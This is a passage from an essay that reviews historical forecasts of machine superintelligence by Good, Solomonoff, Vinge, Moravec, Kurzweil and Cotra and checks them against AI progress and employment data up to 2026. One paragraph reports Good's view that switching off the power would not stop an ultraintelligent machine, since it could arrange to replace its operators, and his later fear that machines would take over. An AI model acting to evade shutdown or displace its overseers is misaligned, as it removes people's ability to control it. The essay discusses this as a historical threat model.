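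He was also right about the importance of language. He thought the machine must handle ordinary language with great ease, so that a teacher could instruct it quickly and it could later instruct the teacher. In 1962 he had predicted that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both depend on meaning. The same language models now translate well and write programs from typed requests. Perhaps his best technical judgment was that nobody had to solve the theory of meaning first, because he believed a neural network could learn it much as a child does.

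Good's proposals for representing meaning closely resembled later practice. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million possible pairs, far too many for a machine to learn every association by counting how often two words occur together. A person who has never seen "ferry" and "fare" together can still connect them, because a ferry resembles a bus and buses have fares. Good wanted machines to make the same kind of connection by grouping words that occur with similar words. For searching documents, he suggested giving every index term and every document a list of numbers and judging how relevant one was to the other by how closely their lists matched, though he warned that the calculation would be enormous. Language models also turn each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, which they learn during training.

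Good also thought that memory should be spread across the network, and he estimated roughly how widely by borrowing a method for coding library cards. Each index term has its own random set of positions on the card, and a clerk punches holes at the positions for every term that applies to the document. Cards can show the most patterns when about half of their positions have holes. If v is the number of positions for each term, N the number on the card and m the number of terms, this happens when (1 − v/N)^m = ½. Good took m to be 20, because twenty questions are usually enough to identify something in the parlour game. Then v/N is about 0.034, so a single word would involve about a thirtieth of the cortex, or some 170 million neurons. He called this not much better than a guess. Modern networks do spread information over many units, though nobody chose the proportion from such a formula.

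Good's learning rule differed from the one used today. Each connection in his network would have a small number of possible strengths. Successful use would give it a small chance of moving up a step, and disuse a small chance of moving down. He made the changes random because connections that moved a full step every time would vary too quickly for the machine to be useful. Modern training avoids this problem by calculating which way to adjust each connection to reduce the network's error, adjusting them all very slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Good expected a teacher to train the machine with rewards and punishments. Developers now use rewards too, but usually after the network has learned most of what it knows by predicting the next word in a vast quantity of text.

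Good's forecast differs most from what happened in the order of events. He expected machines to reach an animal's intelligence first, then a baby's, and then to be educated. He thought the machine should have senses and perhaps artificial limbs, because early lessons would be easier if they were about physical things. Developers of language models went straight to text without building an artificial lizard, and their systems could write essays before they could do most of what a lizard does. Good's stages would therefore have been a bad guide to progress, since someone waiting for the artificial lizard would have missed the approach of machines that write and reason.

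Good may also have overestimated how large an ultraintelligent machine would need to be. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 correspond loosely to synapses, and they amount to about 4% of the 10¹³ synapses in a cortex with 2,000 per neuron. The model produces fluent language with far fewer connections than he attributed to the brain, but it is not ultraintelligent, so it doesn't show that 4% would be enough for the machine he wanted.

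### His doubts, and what he changed

In 1962 Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines below it would be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and other tasks that need a huge memory but only modest intelligence. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but gifted people would find most of the results uninspired.

Good suggested a possible cause for such a ceiling. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as companies and countries can be when they are too large, and it might become "mentally unbalanced". That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are, and why some think genius is close to madness. Good preferred simpler explanations, for example that human heads may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy. A machine has no such limit. A correspondent,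 R. A. Fairthorne, had also warned him that experiments on small networks could be very misleading about large ones. If so, the feeble perceptrons of 1959 were poor evidence either for or against large networks.

Good considered it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. Like the condition he attached in 1959, this affects how to read his date. If "odds on" again meant 60%, and a ceiling would rule the machine out altogether, he would have needed to be 83% sure of success by 1978 without a ceiling to think it as likely as not overall. He probably made the weaker claim that 1978 was his best guess if the project worked at all.

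By 1970 he was drawing on the history of computers as well as on the brain. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived. For the ultraintelligent machine, he referred to an argument he had already published. His central date was some fifteen years later than in 1959, and he had replaced the lizard with the ape and raised his estimate of the price of an artificial neuron. He still expected machines to design better machines and leave people behind. His dates had never come from that argument, so changing them did not weaken it. It describes what would happen after someone built a good enough machine, whether in 1978 or 1994.

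Good became more concerned with what to do if an ultraintelligent machine came early. In 1970 he argued that even a small chance of its arriving soon was worth discussing because the consequences would be so large. He proposed an association to study those consequences and hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980, four years before the earliest date in his own range for the machine's arrival. He thought switching off the power would not be a reliable safeguard, since the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

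The 1965 monograph opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat later obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

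## Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge, 1983 to 1993

Good's artificial lizard turned out to be a poor guide to progress. In the 1980s and 1990s, two other writers named signs to look for. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff listed milestones and calculated how fast machines would improve once they could do research themselves. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave a range of years for superhuman intelligence. He also described what people would notice if it was approaching and if it was not coming.

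### Solomonoff's milestones

By the time he published *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff had spent more than thirty years on machines that draw general rules from examples. He described seven milestones in the development of artificial intelligence, lettered A to G, of which only A had passed.

| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting, where the modern phase of AI began | 1956 |
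| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative work | 1 to 50 years from 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for | A few years after C and D |
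| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 2036 in his worked example |

Most of these estimates start from an earlier milestone, so the uncertainty about the general theory carries through to nearly everything after it. On the range he thought much more likely, the theory would arrive between 1987 and 2010. If "a few years" means three, a machine with roughly human ability would follow between about 1995 and 2023, or as late as 2048 on his widest range. The dates 2022 to 2076 for Milestone G, which appear at the top of an online transcription, are the transcriber's own calculations and count the "few years" as ten.

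Solomonoff called the general theory the most critical bottleneck and complained that too few people were working on it. Companies had begun to make money from expert systems, programs that apply many facts about one field, and this had drawn bright graduate students away from theory. He doubted that expert systems would be enough. They imitate conscious reasoning, and he suspected that people do much of their more interesting thinking unconsciously.

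He also described how far machines were from the next two milestones. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a general AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff thought a machine would have to learn to read English much as a child does, because a phrase's meaning shifts with context and nobody could program every shade of meaning by hand.

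### The infinity point

Solomonoff based his last two milestones on a calculation. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years as long as humans do all the research, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers. He also assumed that people spend a fixed sum each year on machines that can do research. These machines make computing cheaper, so the same sum buys more of them the next year.

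Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with the human community alone as 1. Let x be the amount of computing that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff's two assumptions are then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

The constant A comes from the four-year halving. When c is 1, x must double in four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

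To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = A c x. The first gives x = (dc/dt)/R, so dx/dt = (A/R) c (dc/dt). Integrating from the start, where both c and x are 1, gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1). Putting this back into the first equation leaves an equation in c alone:

dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1)

Once c is large, the community grows at a rate close to (A/2)c². Doubling its size makes it grow four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The infinity point is the date when c becomes infinite.

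In his worked example, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving every four years cuts the price about a thousandfold, to $100 million in 2025, which is where he started the clock. Spending $10 million a year makes R equal to 0.1, and the equation becomes dc/dt = 0.0134 + 0.0866c². Solving it gives these figures:

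| Years after 2025 | Research community (humans = 1) | Price of one brain's worth of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 5.3 | 2 | $2,800 |
| 9.8 | 10 | $115 |
| 10.9 | 100 | About $1 |
| 11.0 | Infinite | Zero |

Machines match the human community, which is Milestone F, when c reaches 2 in about 2030. Solomonoff counted a hundredfold increase as Milestone G, and that comes just before the infinity point in 2036. (He gave the time as 11.11 years, slightly more than the exact solution.)

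The model stops being believable in the fourth row, where the price of a brain's worth of hardware falls from $115 to about $1 in roughly a year. Building a chip factory takes longer than that. In the equations, an idea lowers prices as soon as someone has it, and the thousandth improvement is no harder to find than the first. Solomonoff knew that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. Prices had kept falling only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

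Spending affects the length of the final run less than one might expect. By Solomonoff's figures, spending ten times as much shortens the run to the infinity point from 11 years to 4.6, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to 21.5. The starting date matters more. If computing power per dollar had doubled every eighteen months, the pace Bostrom later used, the thousandfold fall in the cost of computing would have taken 15 years, putting the start of the run in 2000. But the run could not have started then, because no program of that year could do a computer scientist's work. The 2036 date also depends on having software that can do that work.

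In an afterthought, Solomonoff admitted that his hardware price might be three to ten times too low. At the rate of progress he assumed, that would delay the start by six to thirteen years. He thought another error might offset this delay, because one large machine whose parts share all their information should be far more productive than the same hardware split into separate researchers.

Solomonoff worried more about how people would cope with rapid invention than about machines seizing control. A research community a hundred times larger might produce a century's inventions in a year, and he thought people had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use one they could not understand.

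### Which milestones have arrived

Developers have clearly reached Milestone D. Language models can read almost any English text and use what they have read, and they acquired this ability by learning, as Solomonoff recommended. Developers have also reached Milestone C, which requires only that a machine work usefully on self-improvement, with or without human help. AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for later models.

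Whether Milestone E has been reached depends partly on which fields count. Solomonoff suggested mathematics, science and industrial applications. The best models of 2026 meet his standard in mathematics and programming, as the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier suggests, but machines are further behind in industrial work that involves handling objects. If mathematics and programming are enough, the milestone was reached a few years after his more likely range ended, but well within his wider range.

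Solomonoff was wrong about the order in which advances would come. Developers have a general method, training a very large network on a great deal of data, but no general theory of how the trained network solves problems. They have advanced without the theory he considered the critical bottleneck. He had allowed that something superficially like Milestone E might be possible without a theory, though he had in mind a huge collection of expert systems, as in Japan's "fifth generation" computer project.

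Milestones F and G have not been reached. A company can run many thousands of copies of one AI system at once, so copying is no longer the obstacle, but those copies do not yet do as much original research as the world's computer scientists. One test of when they do is whether the price of computing starts to fall twice as fast, as it should under Solomonoff's model when the number of effective researchers doubles.

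### Vinge's window

Vinge first published his forecast in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes the essay in its entry *Singularity*, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." He gave no year, but he wrote that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible, which puts "soon" within about a hundred years. His Singularity is the point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us, and he compared it to the centre of a black hole, beyond which nobody can see. Unlike Solomonoff's infinity point, it does not require anything to become infinite, as he explained in *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005).

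He became more specific ten years later in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
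- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three routes depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress. He thought that linking people to computers would probably be much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human. Having four routes makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, but it also makes the forecast harder to score. Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so it isn't obvious how much more capable a person with a computer must become to count as superhuman.

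Vinge's 1993 paper contains three different claims about timing. In the abstract, he wrote that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", that is, by March 2023. In the main text, he said that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within those thirty years. He then noted the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, a remark that later gave rise to Platt's law. To avoid the same charge, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

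Critics reach different verdicts depending on which of Vinge's sentences they use. Wood (2008), in *Anticipating the singularity*, took the prediction to be 2023 and put the later window in brackets. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling used the start of the window, observing in a talk summarised by Long Now (2004) that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. That was no evidence against Vinge, who had named 2005 as the earliest date that would not surprise him. The claim in the main text has failed, since nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by March 2023. The abstract is harder to judge because "means" is vague. If someone builds a superintelligence in 2029 with chips and methods that existed in 2023, a defender could say that the means existed on time. The window is the clearest of the three claims, and it stays open until the end of 2030.

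Vinge kept to that window in his later forecasts. In *Signs of the Singularity*, an essay in a 2008 special report by *IEEE Spectrum*, he stood by his date of 2030, provided that no great catastrophe intervened. Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he still thought the Singularity was on schedule.

Vinge could reasonably keep the same window in 2010. Suppose that "surprised" meant a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive before 2005 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2030, with the remaining 80% spread evenly over the years between. Since it had not arrived by the end of 2010, the chance of arrival by 2030 would then have been 86%, slightly below the 90% he started with. If it had still not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance would be only about 55%. Anyone who is still 90% sure of arrival by 2030 therefore needs evidence from recent AI progress, because Vinge's original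 forecast no longer supports that figure.

### Signs of arrival and signs of failure

Vinge's window resembles an estimate of hardware alone. He reported that most participants in a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. His own dates fall just inside that range. But he also expected the software to need many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware "substantially more powerful" than the brain. His window should therefore have been later than the hardware dates, unless he expected one of the other routes to succeed first.

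Vinge named several signs that people would notice as the Singularity approached. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite and finally causing the mass unemployment that earlier writers had predicted. Radical ideas would spread faster and soon become commonplace. He recalled that when he began writing, his ideas took decades to become widely known, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Other artists would also struggle, as science-fiction writers already did, to imagine anything beyond what technology would soon make ordinary. The idea of the Singularity would become commonplace too, although the event that triggered the Singularity might surprise even the researchers responsible.

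That last idea has become familiar, and politicians and company directors now argue about superintelligence in public. This is weak evidence that it is near, because people may be talking about it more because a few companies and writers, including Vinge, have promoted it. The speed at which ideas spread is no better a sign, since the internet would have increased it whether or not machines were becoming intelligent.

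Vinge's signs of failure are more useful because some of them are easier to measure. In 1993 he wrote that the Singularity might never come if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could mean that the computers of the time were ten billion times too weak. In that case, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

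This did not happen. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers put more processing units on each chip, and total computing power kept growing. In 2010 Vinge judged that hardware was still keeping to Moravec's forecast.

In 2003 Vinge annotated his 1993 essay, and a later anthology printed it with his notes under the title *Technological Singularity*. He still thought his predicted window was reasonable, but he wrote that the strongest objection was one he had left out, that people might build powerful enough hardware and never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If so, going from a million operations per second to a trillion would only double what software could do. He advised people to watch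 the progress of large software projects and of attempts to apply biological ideas to massively parallel computers.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge described a future without the Singularity. Programmers would go on writing software much as before, and their most ambitious projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers would stop wanting faster chips because no one could use them well, and manufacturers would improve chips more slowly even without reaching a physical limit. He called this future the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined ageing enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

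Most of these signs now point away from failure. Developers have used neural networks, the best-known biological idea in computing, to turn extra hardware into much more capable software, and AI companies compete to buy the newest chips. Developers make these networks by training them, and in the USENIX talk he had also listed training as a form that programming might take near the Singularity. This evidence counts against the failure he feared most. It does not show that the remaining steps will take less than four years, because the same signs would appear if progress continued steadily and superintelligence arrived in 2045.

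### What employment data show

Vinge's prediction about jobs is the easiest of his signs to check against statistics. In the 2008 essay he borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's image of the tasks only people can do as a continent that had become an archipelago by the end of the twentieth century. He asked whether any of the islands was safe from the rising water.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work, up from a gap of about 15% in July 2025. The 19% is a relative gap, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed work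 had grown by 10%, for example, employment in exposed work would have fallen by 11%. Much of the gap came from employers hiring fewer beginners, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in some national surveys. However, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

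Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence in a national household survey that AI had hurt recent graduates' employment. They reasoned that 2026 might be the first year workplaces used AI enough for an effect to show, and that the effect should be clearest in summer, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

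Both findings can be true. A graduate who cannot find programming work may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also compared one summer with earlier ones, so they could miss a gap that had been opening slowly since 2022. Their result still matters for Vinge's forecast because he predicted "true technological unemployment", not just a change in which jobs young people get.

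So far, the data fit only part of what Vinge described. AI may be taking over some tasks that employers used to give beginners in skilled occupations, while experienced people keep their jobs, which is at least compatible with his shrinking elite. Mass unemployment has not arrived as of 2026, but he never said how high unemployment should be at any given time before the Singularity, so this is only mild evidence against a Singularity by 2030. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge also considered a transition that takes less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning, in which case the labour market could look normal until the week it began.

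## Hans Moravec and forecasts from the brain's computing power

The hardware dates that Vinge reported came from Hans Moravec, who had spent much of his career trying to make robots see. Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to do the job of one well-understood part of the brain, then scaled that figure up to the whole brain, whereas Good had tried to size the brain by counting its neurons and synapses. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the calculation.

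### From the retina to the whole brain

He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. To match the retina, a computer must therefore run

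10⁶ detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ ops.

That is only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec agreed that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was estimating the computing power needed by efficient programs that get the same results as groups of about a thousand neurons, without copying how each cell works. His figure is therefore much lower than estimates based on counting signals at synapses.

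The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In a comment published with the paper, Anders Sandberg said the retina may be a poor sample of the brain because it is flat and highly specialised. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neuron count would lower Moravec's estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, although Sandberg mistakenly concluded that the original figure was too small. He roughly estimated 10 billion MIPS himself, based on signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution could as easily have made two small neurons as one large one.

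Moravec also got the retina's volume wrong. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square, but it covers about 11 square centimetres. At the half-millimetre thickness he gave, a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to 2.7 million MIPS. Together, these estimates range from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ ops. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, this ten-thousandfold range shifts the forecast date by only 13 years.

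Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That was a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction. If he had estimated the brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second, the fraction would have been about one three-thousandth, and he could have found that just as plausible. The computing power needed also depended on the software. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 8 million positions a second.

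### A ladder of tasks

Moravec also used thirty years of robot vision to match tasks to machine speeds.

| Speed in MIPS | What a machine can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches, as guided missiles do |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |
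| 100 million | Match general human performance |

Moravec rated a 100-MIPS machine, such as the self-driving van Navlab, as about equal to a housefly. He had evidence only up to 10,000 MIPS, and even at that level he was extrapolating from programs that took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. His estimate for the human brain was 10,000 times higher still, and he had only the comparison with the retina to support it.

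Many experienced AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had barely produced a machine equal to an insect. Moravec answered that the field had hardly had a chance for thirty of those years, because AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. The early AI centres had owned some of the largest computers in the world. As money became scarce, they bought cheaper machines, and later they used the savings from falling prices to buy computers for more people rather than faster ones. A 1-MIPS machine cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, about $10,000 by the middle of the decade and $1,000 in 1990. After that, researchers' machines got faster, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

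Moravec's own price table shows that he exaggerated. It lists the PDP-1 of 1960 at 0.12 MIPS and the Sun-3 workstation of 1986 at 2.05 MIPS, a 17-fold rise. That is still far less than 100,000-fold, so the figures are consistent with a weaker version of his explanation.

Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec's argument implied that funders should dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with an example in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and computing power doubles every year. They succeed in year 20. If the same budget instead pays for ten researchers with a $10 million computer each, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. His answer is sensible, but it means that the date does not depend on hardware alone.

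Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were biased, because researchers had long regarded vision, speech and chess as problems of computing speed. Progress on them had, unsurprisingly, followed improvements in hardware. Other researchers had chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Włodzisław Duch, another commenter, added that Japan's fifth-generation project had emphasised speed and achieved little. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and enormous stores of knowledge.

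Later progress in language mostly supports Moravec. Programmers spent decades trying to write down what a machine must know to understand ordinary text, and had much less success than developers who trained large networks on fast hardware. But those developers also needed huge amounts of text from the internet, so Hanson's researchers were right that knowledge was a limit, even if writing it out by hand was the wrong way to supply it.

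### Moravec's dates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and strong AI to arrive, in about 2010. Ten years after the book, Moravec had raised the brain figure tenfold but still thought supercomputers would be fast enough by about 2008. However, he saw no reason for anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine that did what any person could do. He now thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

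His price table provides a check on this date. The best value in 1997 was a home computer that gave 119 MIPS per $1,000, so computing had to become about 840,000 times cheaper, which takes nearly 20 doublings of computing power per dollar. That would happen by 2017 with a doubling every year, by 2027 with one every eighteen months, and by 2036 with one every two years.

He was less definite about when machines would think like people. The 2020s, which some people quote as his date for human-level AI, was his date for cheap hardware. In one reply to a commenter he wrote of working "towards AI around 2020". In another he described a plan for four decades of robot development, with robots moving and perceiving as well as lizards by 2010. In the paper he compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills,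 and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

### Kurzweil and Joy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of forecast famous. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, two hundred times Moravec's figure. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2023. He allowed more time for the software, which he thought people would develop partly by studying the brain, and predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. That forecast is still open, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The bet's rules require two-hour interviews, a much harder test than the five-minute conversations that GPT-4.5 passed.

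Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity, by which he meant a profound transformation of human abilities, at 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he calculated that $1,000 would by then buy 10²⁶ operations per second, as much as he attributed to all human brains together. If people spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, they would add a billion times that amount annually. The date is when he expected that much hardware to exist, and he did not derive from the amount what the hardware would be able to do.

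Oddly, the calculation also keeps computing power growing along much the same curve for decades after the 2020s, when Kurzweil expected machines to match people. Yudkowsky recalls asking him in about 2004 why machines that thought thousands of times faster than people would not speed the curve up. Kurzweil answered that it would take their research to keep the curve on track. Solomonoff had instead assumed that more researchers mean faster doubling, so his model reaches infinity in 2036.

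Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil presented these dates mainly as a warning. Moravec suggested that people build arks and adopt "a seafaring life". Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read both men and was alarmed, and in April 2000 he published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Joy had assumed that Moore's law would hold only until about 2010, but progress in building electronic parts from single molecules persuaded him that it could last until 2030. Computers would then be about a million times as powerful as in 2000, which he thought was enough for the machines that Moravec and Kurzweil described. He worried that he was helping to make the tools that would replace the human species, and he urged scientists to give up research that might lead to self-replicating robots, engineered germs or nanomachines.

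Joy knew the computer industry well, so his 2030 date gives some support to the forecast that Moore's law would continue and the hardware would arrive. It does not support the forecast of machine intelligence, because he did not make his own estimate of the brain's computing power and had no new evidence about software.

### Was the hardware forecast right?

Supercomputers reached Moravec's computing targets ahead of his schedule. Yudkowsky says Moravec was nearly right about when they would reach 10¹³ operations per second, and gives the actual year as 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already doing 35 trillion (3.5 × 10¹³) in 2002. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's later and higher target of 10¹⁴ in 2005. Nobody could make either machine do anything close to the full range of human intellectual work.

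Hardware as cheap as Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time, if graphics processors count. In October 2022 the chip company Nvidia began selling its RTX 4090 card for $1,599, with a top speed of about 83 trillion calculations a second. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 95 trillion for each $1,000 of 1997 money, just short of Moravec's 100 trillion, but this excludes the price of the computer the card plugs into. The card reaches its top speed only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Moravec was thinking of a general-purpose computer, and an ordinary desktop processor of 2022 ran at something like a million MIPS, about 1% of his target. Dan Clemmensen, one of his commenters, had questioned the assumption of a general-purpose computer in 1998 and suggested adding cheap specialised chips to an ordinary machine.

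Memory fell much further short of Moravec's forecast than speed did. He thought the brain's synapses held about 100 million megabytes, and that a computer should have about one megabyte for each MIPS. The RTX 4090 has 24,000 megabytes, about 4,000 times less than his figure for the brain. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, but it bought less than a two-hundredth of that, so his speed forecast was further off than Moravec's.

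Training ChatGPT took far more computing power than a $1,000 machine could supply, even though OpenAI released it only a few weeks after that card went on sale. Training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, took about 10²³ operations. A computer running at 10¹⁴ operations per second would need a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to do that many.

Moravec partly foresaw how much computing power training would need. He wrote in 1998 that factories might train robots on computers 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, and then copy the results into every robot. Such a computer could have trained GPT-3 in 12 days but would have needed 12 years for Llama 3.1, which took Meta about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In setting his date, Moravec allowed for the price of running a mind but not the much larger cost of training one.

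### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to fill that gap in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when anyone could afford it. She compared this amount with biological quantities, which she called anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, counts six.

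| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain performs from birth to the age of 32 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network of about the brain's power on tasks that take seconds or minutes |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, on tasks that take hours or days |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, on tasks that take weeks to years |
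| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
| Evolution | All nervous systems have performed since the first neurons |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a developer needs to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. The developer can tell immediately if the task is guessing words, but it might take a year if the task is running a company.

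This choice can change the estimate by a factor of 3,600. By Yudkowsky's account, the report assumed a network that uses 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience and needs about 10¹³ rounds of training. Training then takes 10²⁹ operations if each round covers a second and 3.6 × 10³² if each covers an hour, and nothing about the brain shows which length is right.

The lifetime anchor is the closest to Moravec's approach, and there was already evidence against it when Cotra published. At Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations by age 32, or in about a billion seconds. Training GPT-3 had recently taken about that many, and GPT-3 was nowhere near human level. Either the brain does more computation than Moravec thought or people learn far more efficiently than GPT-3 did.

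Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were too low. She then projected the price of computing, how much developers would spend, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result with less computation. According to the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, the report gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

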